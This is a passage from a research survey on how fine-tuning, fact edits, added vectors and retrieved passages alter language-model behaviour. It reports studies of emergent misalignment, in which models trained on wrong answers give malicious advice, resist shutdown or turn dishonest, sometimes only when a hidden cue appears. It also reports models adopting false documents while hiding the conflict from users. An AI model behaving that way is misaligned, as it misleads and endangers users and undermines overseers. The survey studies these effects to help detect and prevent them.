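The most serious effects change how a model behaves towards people. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and found that false statements can have the same effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in one of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and then asked it 44 questions designed to bring out harmful intentions. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers in the same fields did not. A model trained on wrong car advice, for example, suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed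 money quickly. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and they are also harder to find in a large dataset.

To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into many directions, or features. Fine-tuning on wrong answers had strengthened a feature that was most active on speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in the original model made it misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that adopting a bad one is an easy way to make all the wrong answers more likely at once. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the source of such features and found recurring stories about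 villains and domination.

Training may also change what a model treats as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares emergent misalignment with ordinary character training, in which a model learns to speak as a particular character. Emergent misalignment broadly changed the model's internal representation of which statements are true, well beyond the subject of the harmful training data, whereas character training hardly changed it.

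### Odd effects of harmless text

Later in 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a similar spread of behaviour from training text that contained no wrong answers to serve as a warning. They called it weird generalisation. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 names from John James Audubon's *The Birds of America* (1838) that have since gone out of use. The model then took on a nineteenth-century persona in conversations unrelated to birds.

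A likely explanation is that the old names were much more common in nineteenth-century writing. Suppose each name is ten times as likely in a text from that period, and the odds of such a text start at one in a million. After eight names, the odds are 10⁸/10⁶, or 100 to 1 in favour. Training doesn't literally do this calculation, but writing like someone from the 1830s makes all the training answers more likely, just as playing a villain makes wrong advice more likely.

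The bird-name experiment is the closest of these cases to ordinary factual training, because the text contained only names that naturalists had used. The effect was much weaker in models with openly available weights. The training set also contained only archaic names, and nobody would assemble such a set by accident.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, looked for less artificial examples. Their automated search found 6,575 sets of about 150 questions and answers that read like normal training data but cause one of eight unexpected behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. For example, a model fine-tuned on one set of everyday questions and answers apologised repeatedly when criticised. The search used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the sets also caused the same behaviour in all five other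 models the researchers tried.

Machine-learning researchers then read 64 of the sets and guessed the effects. In 63% of trials, the 21 participants who passed an attention check named a behaviour that the data caused, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 86% of trials. Much of its success came from guessing that a model would resist shutdown, which two-thirds of the sets caused. In 57% of trials, it named the specific behaviour that the search had aimed for, compared with 21% for the participants.

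The search found a lot of such data, but it can't show how often a developer would run into it. Many of the effects were also modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained a model on the same data again. However, there are reports of such effects in released models. Ye and colleagues report that data meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it more dishonest, which was discovered only after release. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites another case, in which a quirk that OpenAI had trained into one persona appeared throughout a deployed model.

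### Side effects of editing single facts

Developers can edit a fact directly in the weights instead of training the model further. ROME, one of the best-known methods, treats a feed-forward layer as a set of keys and values and changes the weights so that one key returns a new value. The edit can also change the model's answers to other prompts that partly match the key.

According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), edits that pass the usual tests on rewordings and unrelated facts can still fail when people ask natural questions or when developers make many edits in a row. The edits also tend not to update related facts. In one benchmark that *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews, edits to the weights carried over to connected facts less than half the time, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

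Standard tests can also miss changes in behaviour. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares a model's longer answers before and after ROME edits to facts that included the capital of Albania. The edited model often brought up the politics of Albania and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception. A standard test based on the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" had shown almost no change.

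The damage grows with the number of edits. *KLOD* (2026) attributes this to small, unintended shifts in the probabilities of other answers, which may add up over many edits. Newer methods limit these shifts. With *FisherEdit* (2026), perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000, while two older methods lost accuracy on programming and science questions. Where developers store a fact can also matter. On one of two test sets, EngramEdit's changes to a memory table disturbed unrelated facts much less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

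*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) notes that most studies of knowledge updating check only related facts chosen in advance, so they don't show which other facts an update has corrupted.

### Does the same happen in pretraining?

Most of the changes in behaviour come from fine-tuning on small datasets in which every example pushes the model the same way. In pretraining, 208 old bird names would have little effect among trillions of tokens, many of them about modern birds. Wang and colleagues also found that natural, human-written data caused broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned. They advise developers to check data most carefully near the end of training, which implies that earlier data matters less.

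This reply is fairly strong for facts that a model learns in initial pretraining. It is weaker for facts that developers add to a finished model, because the model trains on that text last and the text often covers a single subject. Sun and colleagues found priming in continued pretraining as well as fine-tuning, and the jumps that Gu and colleagues describe occur in initial pretraining.

### Can developers predict the effects?

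Several of these effects follow regular patterns. The probability of a keyword predicts priming, and a model's size predicts how common a fact must be for the model to learn it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's hidden states before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would bring out misaligned answers.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a pattern in how bad conduct spreads. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or flattering advice on one subject, varied the training settings, and measured how often the models did the same on other subjects. If p is the rate of such answers on the training subject and q the rate on another subject, then approximately

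Φ⁻¹(q) = a + b·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For each pair of subjects in their main analysis, one line with the same a and b fitted all five models well, explaining at least 90% of the variation.

Common ways to restrain training, such as penalising large weights, hardly changed the slope b. They reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice. The slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.37 when only the last three layers were trained and 0.63 when only the first three were. For example, if the rate of unsafe answers to medical questions rises from 50% to 84%, which is one standard deviation, a rate of 16% on do-it-yourself questions rises to about 36% with a slope of 0.63 and about 26% with a slope of 0.37. The choice of layers made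 little difference for flattery.

The line is less reliable for a model that the researchers did not use to fit it, explaining a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery. It also applies only to behaviour that the training data already shows and that someone has chosen to measure. For example, a developer who trains a model on bird names would have no reason to test whether it responds as if it were in the nineteenth century.

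### Does mixing in other data help?

Mixing in correct data often helps. When Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was wrong. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. After 35 training steps on secure code, a misaligned model gave almost no misaligned answers, and training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. But the feature linked to dubious characters became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, even though tests still showed no misalignment.

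Diluting harmful training data with ordinary data can also hide a problem instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mixture of ordinary and harmful recipes, in which all the harmful recipes were for fish. The models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but gave some when the conversation turned to fish or the sea.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can even strengthen an effect. When they mixed modern bird names with archaic ones, the share of nineteenth-century answers from an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 8.1% to 71.9%, but only for prompts with a cue that had accompanied the archaic names in training. Without the modern names, the training data left it unclear whether the old style went with the cue or with naming birds in general, and adding them resolved the ambiguity.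 Adding unrelated data weakened the effect.

Diluting the new text enough to prevent side effects could also make each fact too rare for the model to learn.

### What would show the risk to be small

The most useful evidence would come from training on text that developers want to add, such as a year of news, a medical reference work or a company's manuals. Researchers would train several copies of a large model on many rewritings of each collection, and other copies for just as long on text that the model already knew. If, apart from knowing the new facts, copies from different groups differed no more than copies from the same group, the side effects would be too small to matter.

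The comparison would have to include long answers and tasks the model carries out as an agent, since short tests have missed changes in behaviour. Some prompts should share the wording or layout of the new text, because errors spread most to such prompts and hidden effects have appeared with them. An automated search for differences, given no information about what the training text contained, should run alongside the planned tests.

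The collections should also be a random sample of those in use, to show how common serious side effects are. Even if some appeared, the risk could still be manageable, as long as people or models reading the text beforehand had predicted nearly all of them and a remedy removed them without making the model forget the new facts.

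## What happens when outside knowledge is added to a model's embeddings

Adding vectors that another system has learned for entities such as Tarnwick could change a language model's answers in ways that are hard to foresee, because developers can't read the vectors beforehand the way they can read training text.

### How outside vectors enter a model

Many systems that add outside vectors start from a knowledge graph, with facts such as Tarnwick → mayor → Nora Fell. A method called TransE learns a vector for every entity and every relation, so that for each fact

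vector(Tarnwick) + vector(mayor) ≈ vector(Nora Fell)

These numbers mean nothing to a language model, which arranges its own vectors differently. Engineers therefore train an adapter, a small network that converts the outside vectors into a form the model can use. The converted vectors can enter the model in three places:

- **At the input.** The vector takes up a position in the prompt like an extra token. Researchers call it a soft token, because it belongs to no word in the vocabulary.
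- **In a hidden state.** The software adds the vector to the hidden state at some layer, or puts it in the hidden state's place.
- **In attention.** The software stores each fact as a key, for "the mayor of Tarnwick", and a value, for "Nora Fell". When the model's hidden state matches the key, attention brings in the value, just as it brings in information from earlier tokens.

*KBLaM* (2024) adds knowledge through the model's attention layers, with a separate key and value for each fact at every layer. *AtlasKV* (2025) extends the method to knowledge graphs with a billion facts.

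### The argument that behaviour becomes unpredictable

The argument against this kind of blending has four steps:

1. In training, a text-only model processes only the embeddings of its own vocabulary and the hidden states that result from them.
2. A vector from another system may lie far from all of these.
3. Training has not fixed how the model responds to such a vector, so the response could be almost anything.
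4. People can't read the vector to check what it will contribute.

Experiments with speech show that a model can use an input vector that lies far outside the usual range of its embeddings. Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026), in *Are All Models Multimodal?*, froze the weights of several small language models and trained adapters to turn recorded speech into soft tokens. With the best adapter, Gemma 3 4B transcribed clear recordings with a word error rate of 3.0%.

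The soft tokens that worked did not resemble word embeddings. The researchers compared them using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2, a typical word embedding had a cosine of 0.63 with its nearest neighbour, while a typical soft token had only 0.12 to 0.14 with the nearest word embedding.

Closeness to word embeddings didn't guarantee success either. The researchers tried to reuse Gemma 2's speech adapters with Gemma 3 by fitting a map between the two models' vocabularies. One version of the map placed the soft tokens among Gemma 3's word embeddings, but the model then made 2.7 errors for every word spoken.

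The map worked only on the kind of vector it was fitted on. A map fitted on one adapter's soft tokens gave an error rate of 3.2% with that adapter, but such maps failed completely in 14 of 16 tests with an adapter for a different speech encoder. A single map fitted on both adapters' soft tokens worked for both, so the failures came from gaps in the training examples rather than a lack of capacity.

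Even a small change in how an adapter is trained can make a map fitted on an earlier adapter much less accurate. Kielian and colleagues trained two adapters for the same speech encoder from the same starting point, on the same data in the same order, but with different optimizers, the programs that adjust the weights. When they sent the second adapter's output through the map fitted on the first, the error rate rose from 3.2% to 40.5%, and 286 of 2,620 recordings produced no text. With another encoder, the same change raised the error rate only from 4.3% to 6.5%.

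The third step of the argument is therefore too strong as a general claim. A model can respond reliably to foreign vectors of a kind the connection was trained to handle, but its response to other kinds, even quite similar ones, is hard to predict.

### Glitch tokens

Ordinary language models already contain some badly trained embeddings. In early 2023, researchers found that GPT-3 models could not repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own token. Land and Bartolo later connected such glitch tokens to differences between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. If a string is common in the tokenizer's text but almost absent from the training text, it gets its own token, but training hardly adjusts that token's embedding.

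Glitch tokens are still a problem. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite reports of them in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They also tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models. On average, the models failed to repeat, spell or count the characters of 14.9% of tokens. This is a broad definition of a glitch token, since a model can miscount the letters of a word it otherwise handles well.

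In one example, when a prompt contained "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, the model described a game about building forts. It gave the right description when the software split the same string into ordinary tokens. Substitutions like this reduced the average failure rate to 2.3% without changing the weights.

The fort-building answer was fluent but wrong, which makes the error harder to notice than gibberish. A badly placed vector from a knowledge graph could cause the same kind of error. But engineers train an adapter specifically to produce vectors that the model can use, whereas glitch tokens arise by accident when their embeddings get too little training.

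### Four failed attempts to add a memory

Wind (2026), in *Prometheus Mind*, tried to give a frozen 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a memory for new facts, and recorded the methods that failed.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the embeddings of a fact's parts and add them to the hidden states | The model ignored the signal |
| Train a network to convert facts into hidden states | Training converged, but the model's output did not change |
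| Replace hidden states near the last layer with the fact's embedding | The model repeated itself: "Mark Mark Mark Mark" |
| Train the whole injection system together | It worked on all the training facts and no new ones |

Wind's explanation, which is close to the first three steps of the argument, is that a frozen model has learned to process its own hidden states, so it ignores vectors from outside that range or becomes unstable. In the second attempt, the model's later layers probably responded too weakly to the added vectors. Wind suggests that the model learned to bypass them, but a frozen model can't learn.

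The fourth failure would be the easiest to miss, because the system would pass any test that used only its training facts.

The method that worked used vectors the model already had. A language model's last step scores each possible next token by comparing the hidden state with that token's row in an output matrix. To supply the answer "chef", Wind took the row for "chef" and offered it to attention as a value near the last layer:

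value = α · (w / ‖w‖) · ‖h‖

Here w is the row, h is the hidden state, ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector, and α is a constant. The formula stretches the row to match the hidden state's length, because hidden states had a length of about 700 and rows about 1. The software supplied the value only for the first token of the answer, because otherwise the model repeated it.

This method gave the right answer for seven of eight new facts, while a trained replacement for the output rows got all eight wrong. Eight facts are too few to establish a success rate. The method also does less than a memory should, because a vector that points towards "chef" so near the output mostly makes the model more likely to write "chef" and leaves hardly any layers to reason about the fact with. The method can't yet supply an answer of several tokens, such as "New York".

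### Adapters that carry new facts

*ConceptFormer* (Barmettler, Bernstein and Rossetto, 2025) adds facts at the input, where all the model's layers can use them. It trains an adapter to compress each entity's neighbours in the knowledge graph Wikidata into 1 to 20 vectors, then inserts these after the entity's name in the prompt. During training, GPT-2 had to complete sentences that stopped just before a fact, and training adjusted only the adapter.

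The researchers tested the system on entities that the adapter had not been trained to describe. The table shows the percentage of cases in which every token of the correct answer was among the model's ten most likely choices.

| Model and source of facts | Wikipedia sentences | Synthetic sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no added facts | 19.5 | 8.5 |
| GPT-2, facts as text | 32.4 | 41.3 |
| GPT-2, 1 vector | 61.1 | 28.8 |
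| GPT-2, 15 vectors | 72.5 | 38.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, facts as text | 90.6 | 72.2 |

The vectors clearly helped, and a single vector replaced an average of 130 tokens of text. On Wikipedia sentences, their large advantage over text is less convincing, because the adapter had trained on such sentences, whereas GPT-2 had not been trained to use facts given as text. This version of GPT-2 also has only about 0.1 billion parameters and weak reading comprehension. Llama 2 made much better use of the text.

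Nishat, Coletta and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Knowledge Graphs and Language Models for Factual Accuracy*, worked with larger models and TransE vectors. They first trained the adapter alone, then together with the language model's output layer. On questions from Wikidata, a 1.1-billion-parameter model gave exact answers 65.2% of the time, compared with 53.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the figures were 66.4% and 65.7%, a difference of about four questions in a test of 633. But the gains didn't shrink steadily with size. On a central bank's data about company ownership, the larger model improved from 64.8% to 71.3%.

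An entity vector can help separate companies with similar names. On the bank's data, one fine-tuned model confused BetaCorp with Beta Corp Spa and named the wrong company as a bank's controller. The two companies have different owners, so a vector learned from the ownership links can distinguish them. This requires identifying the entity a question is about, and the researchers supplied that information with each question.

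Adding knowledge through attention can also work for new facts. *SR-KI* (Yu, Huang and Liu, 2025) stored Wikidata facts as keys and values for a frozen 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on subject-relation pairs absent from training. The test also asked for a random letter that identified the fact behind each answer. With 100 stored facts, the system gave the right letter 98% of the time, compared with 67% when the same facts were in the prompt as text. But the answers were closer to the correct ones when the facts were in the prompt, scoring 0.99 on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.85 for the stored facts.

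### A world model joined to GPT-2

The designs so far supply separate facts. Niimi (2026), in *The Mouth is Not the Brain*, connected a language model to a small world model, which represents how the properties of smartphones and their buyers go together. The world model is a deep Boltzmann machine, a network that gives every combination of properties a number called its energy. Lower energy means a more probable combination:

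P(v) ∝ Σₕ exp(−E(v, h))

Here v is a list of 160 yes-or-no properties, including brand, price range and rating, and h stands for hidden units that capture patterns among them. Niimi trained the network on about 53,000 Amazon reviews. It learned, for example, that cheap Apple phones are unusual. Moving Apple phones from the premium to the entry-level price range raised the energy by 22%, whereas moving minor-brand phones from the middle range to entry level lowered it by 1%.

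An adapter then turned the hidden units into 16 soft tokens for a frozen GPT-2, which wrote a review. The system predicted real reviews with a loss of 3.32, compared with 3.52 when an adapter received the properties directly, without the world model, and 4.74 when Niimi fine-tuned all of GPT-2 instead. Changing the rating from five stars to one made the reviews much more negative, while changing the price or brand hardly affected their tone.

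This is some evidence that a separate world model can steer a language model in a controlled way. But the world model has only 31,000 parameters and covers one kind of product. The prompt also stated the product's name, price and average rating in words, so some of the content could have come from the prompt instead of the vectors. A stable tone also doesn't show that the reviews described the new price or brand correctly.

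The energy helps with predictability because developers can read it before GPT-2 writes anything and could use it to flag an implausible combination of properties. But they can't interpret the 16 vectors that carry the information to GPT-2.

### Vectors that contain no facts

Developers can misjudge what a vector contributes even when the system works well. G-Retriever gives a language model the same knowledge graph twice, as text and as a vector called a soft token. Its designers concluded that the two complemented each other. In *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the soft token was nearly the same for every graph, with cosine similarities of 0.985 to 0.998 between inputs.

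Replacing an example's soft token with one from another example changed accuracy by less than two points on all three benchmarks. A constant vector, trained in a system that had never received a graph, did as well as the original token. But setting the soft token to zero lowered accuracy by 60 to 82 points. The model had come to depend on the vector as a general instruction for the task, while the facts came from the text. Removing the text lowered accuracy by 19 to 51 points.

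*Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023) reports that in tests of earlier systems, including ERNIE and KnowBert, random facts helped as much as the right ones across 12 datasets.

It is hard to tell whether a model uses an added vector by looking inside the model. *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* (2026) finds that two models attend to graph tokens at every layer. But *When Graph Tokens Sink* (2026) finds that the graph tokens with the most extreme internal activity are not the main carriers of information about the graph.

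These results strongly support the last step of the argument, that people can't check the vectors by reading them. They also show that a good benchmark score doesn't prove the vectors carry facts, because G-Retriever scored well with vectors that carried almost none.

### Making the connection safer

Training the language model and the outside vectors together avoids much of the mismatch, and the vectors can become a normal kind of input. Gemma 3's developers, for instance, included images in its training, with vectors from an image encoder in place of word embeddings. But joint training doesn't ensure that the model uses the facts. Di Francesco and colleagues found the same nearly constant soft tokens when they fine-tuned the language model along with the adapter.

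A gate that can close limits the harm from an unsuitable vector. Engram's gate, for example, can block most of a stored vector that doesn't fit the context. Ordinary attention is a weaker safeguard, because many small weights can add up. Suppose each of 100 prompt tokens has an attention score of 3 and each irrelevant stored fact a score of 0. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so the stored facts' share is

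- with 100 facts, 100 / (100 + 100e³) ≈ 5%
- with 10,000 facts, 10,000 / (10,000 + 100e³) ≈ 83%.

Yu and colleagues observed a similar loss of focus. With 10,000 stored facts, KBLaM's accuracy at naming the right letter fell from 97% to 1%. Their own system, which trains one layer to select relevant facts and keeps only the best 100, still scored 78%. But both systems became worse at declining unanswerable questions as the store grew.

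Limiting a vector's length can also help. Kielian and colleagues replaced many of Gemma 3's word embeddings with ones converted from another model, and Gemma 3 answered 77.5% of a set of two-option questions correctly, compared with 78.7% originally. With vectors that had the same directions but about one-fiftieth of the normal length, it did no better than guessing. But the right length isn't always that of a word embedding. In another model, the speech tokens that worked were about 13 times as long.

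Such checks on the vectors can't replace tests of the model's answers. One method of converting the embeddings placed 98% of them nearest to the correct word, yet Gemma 3 scored only 54% with them. Developers should test the model on facts absent from the adapter's training data, and swap vectors between entities to see whether the answers change to match. They should also compare the results with those from a trained vector that carries no outside knowledge, a control that *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (2025) uses for knowledge graphs.

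Supplying the fact as text avoids most of these difficulties. The sentence "Nora Fell is the mayor of Tarnwick" uses embeddings that the model was trained to process, and anyone can read it in the prompt. It takes up more tokens than a vector, and the model may still answer "Owen Hatch". But a developer can then see that the model failed to use the correct information in its prompt. A system can also use vectors for the search and text for the answer, as Co-LMLM does.

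### What larger models might do

The language models in the experiments with outside vectors have at most 13 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 8 billion. A leading model is trained on far more varied input, which might help it handle unfamiliar vectors. Its weights also store many more facts that an outside vector could contradict. Results from small models that store little about an entity are therefore poor evidence of what happens when a vector for Nora Fell contradicts twelve years of training text about Owen Hatch.

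The experiments also mostly measure whether the model answers correctly. The reported failures are ignored facts, repetition, missing text and wrong answers, not deception or other misconduct. But researchers would have to test for changes in conduct to find them, using long answers and tasks unrelated to the added facts. Such a test on a large model, with the same facts supplied once as vectors and once as text, would show whether blending makes behaviour less predictable than retrieval does.

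## How text supplied in the prompt changes a model's behaviour

A model may ignore a correct passage in its prompt, or repeat a false one without warning the user. So a developer who has read a passage still doesn't know what the model will do with it, though supporters of retrieval expect the method to be predictable because it supplies facts as text that people can read.

### When a passage contradicts the weights

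In the Tarnwick example, a knowledge conflict arises when the prompt reports that Nora Fell has taken office but the weights still favour Owen Hatch. Training and the passage both affect the scores of the possible next words, and the difference between two scores sets the odds:

odds of "Nora" against "Owen" = e^(score of "Nora" − score of "Owen")

If "Owen" would score 5 points higher than "Nora" without the passage, it would be e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely. If the passage raises the score of "Nora" by 4 points and doesn't change the score of "Owen", "Owen" is still about 2.7 times as likely. If the passage raises the score of "Nora" by 7 points instead, "Nora" becomes about 7.4 times as likely. The answer therefore depends on the initial 5-point gap, which a reader can't learn from the passage.

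*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines cases in which four open models gave an outdated answer even though their weights also contained the newer one. Starting the prompt with a date brought out the newer answer in 61 to 81% of these cases. However, the paper's method for detecting such conflicts did little better than chance on new subjects, so a developer wouldn't know which answers to check.

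Augenstein reports that altered passages changed models' answers about static facts, such as a person's birthplace, more easily than their answers about facts that change over time, such as who a city's mayor is. One might expect the opposite, since birthplaces don't change. Given this result, retrieved text may be least effective on the facts that most often need updating.

Tests with invented conflicts probably exaggerate this resistance. When Augenstein's group collected real passages for checking claims, few contradicted what the models had learned, and the models rejected passages less often than in those tests. The model's design also matters. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, found that Atlas, a model built for retrieval, relied more on the retrieved text than on its weights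 when it could use either.

### Correct answers abandoned for false passages

Relying on the passage helps only if the passage is right. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave false documents to GPT-5.4, Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They chose exam questions in health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model wrote a convincing document supporting a wrong answer. One question describes a young man with a stab wound to the chest and very low blood pressure. The right treatment is to drain fluid from around his heart, but the document recommends draining the space around the lung.

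With the document in the prompt, the models usually switched to the wrong answer. The only test where they mostly kept the right answer was FaithEval, an older test whose false claims are more obvious. Across all the tests, about a third of responses mentioned the conflict to the user, and those responses were much more likely to keep the right answer. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek often noted the conflict in their reasoning but not in the explanation they gave the user.

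The experiment may overstate how easily false text misleads a model. The prompt didn't specify whether to answer from the document or from the model's own knowledge, and many retrieval systems instruct a model to use only the supplied text. A model could reasonably treat the document as the intended source, but it should still have mentioned that the document was wrong.

Luo and colleagues also gave the models realistic tasks, such as using the false document to update an emergency department's protocol. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones, whose errors users are least likely to catch. Only Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were less willing to do a task when other people would rely on the result. The same five models rated the documents' plausibility, so experts in each field might rank them differently.

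Agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools, also do badly when two passages contradict each other. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave agents a question and two passages. Accuracy ranged from 39 to 65% when both passages supported the correct answer and from 3 to 7% when they disagreed. The accuracy of an agent running GPT-5 fell from 58.4% to 3.2%. If one of the passages was right, picking one at random would have scored much higher, so strict scoring may explain part of the drop.

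In longer tasks, the agents mentioned conflicting answers most often in the first tenth of their work. Some then gave a wrong final answer without telling the user about any remaining doubt. Changing the agents' instructions often made them admit uncertainty more, but also made them less accurate.

Another approach is to intervene inside the model. The method in *WET* measures a model's internal uncertainty about which source or timeline applies, and adjusts some of its attention only when that uncertainty is high. It reduced invented answers by up to 22.4%. Most customers of commercial models cannot use it because they cannot change the model's internal calculations.

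### Passages that distract

A passage can do harm without contradicting anything. Searches often return text on the right topic that doesn't contain the answer. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how misleading such passages are. They told a model to answer from one passage or, if it didn't contain the answer, to output "NO-RESPONSE". For a passage without the answer,

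distracting effect = 1 − P("NO-RESPONSE")

If the probability that the model declines to answer is 0.1, the passage has a distracting effect of 0.9. The researchers called passages above 0.8 hard distractors and those below 0.2 weak ones. They placed each kind next to a passage that did contain the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of their seven models.

| Model | Right passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
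|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 |

Hard distractors lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points across the seven models, and even the largest model lost 6. One question asked which film has the song "On the Road Again". The right passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor described it as a misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but a small model still gave that film as its answer.

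Amiraz and colleagues found that stronger search systems return irrelevant passages that are more distracting to the language model, because text that a good search system mistakes for relevant also tends to mislead the model. Re-sorting the results with a second model made the highest-ranked irrelevant passages even more distracting. A developer who improves the search will miss fewer relevant passages, but the irrelevant ones that remain may cause more errors.

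Fine-tuning can make a model more resistant to distractors. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 800 questions, many paired with hard distractors. When none of the supplied passages contained the answer, the model's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 12.8% to 32.0%. Those answers could only have come from its weights, so this method suits developers who want the model to fall back on what it learned in training, but not those who want it to answer only from approved documents.

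Even an unrelated sentence in the prompt can lower the score a model gives to a correct answer it has learned. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put different sentences before "The capital of Germany is" and measured how the score of "Berlin" changed. The last column below converts each change into odds relative to a word whose score stays the same.

| Text placed first | Change in the score of "Berlin" | Odds multiplied by |
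|---|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 | 120 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 | 6 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 | 0.3 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 | 0.1 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 | 0.07 |

The longer sentence about computers lowered the score of "Berlin" almost as much as the false statement about Munich did. The false statement is still riskier, because it also gives the model a plausible wrong answer.

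The researchers traced part of the effect to a few attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier words. The hidden state for "Germany" still contained the model's information about the country. But each head's attention weights add up to 1, so attention to the words about computers left less for the question, and the heads contributed less to the answer "Berlin". The researchers then blocked about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added text. On four tests of reasoning and reading, this restored 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text, and in separate checks the model kept most of the benefit of helpful text. The models had about 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

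### Position and length

The order of the passages seems to matter less than their content. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) concludes that position has little effect in realistic retrieval, although language models use text in some parts of a prompt better than in others. Arranging passages to suit the model worked no better than putting them in random order. For more than 60% of the test questions, searches returned passages that lowered accuracy, and moving the top results to a favourable position can move one of these passages there too. Developers would therefore gain more by removing such passages than by reordering them.

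A prompt's length can by itself lower a model's accuracy. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports tests of five models on mathematics, question answering and programming. Accuracy fell substantially as the prompts grew longer, even when a model could recite all the evidence word for word. In one case it fell by 24.2% with no distracting content in the prompt.

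Developers therefore face a trade-off when deciding how many passages to supply. With more passages, the prompt is more likely to contain the right one, but it is also longer and more likely to contain distractors.

### Unsafe answers from safe documents

Retrieval can also make a model more likely to answer harmful questions. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked 11 models 5,592 questions that they should have refused. Each model answered each question twice, once without documents and once with five Wikipedia paragraphs found by keyword search. Another model judged whether the answers were safe. Eight of the models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval.

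The paragraphs were rarely the source of the harm, since 94.7% of the sets contained no harmful answer. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses for five of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

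For Llama 3 8B, the overall rate with retrieval is

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%.

More than four-fifths of its unsafe answers therefore came when the documents were safe. Gemma 7B looked safe partly because it was bad at using documents, and it refused 22% of harmless questions when the answer was in the prompt.

An and colleagues found two patterns in the unsafe answers. In some, the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about countering climate change denial into a speech promoting denial. In others, it added harmful information from its own weights, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training doesn't fully carry over to retrieval, because the training mostly uses questions without documents, whereas in retrieval the model has to summarise sources.

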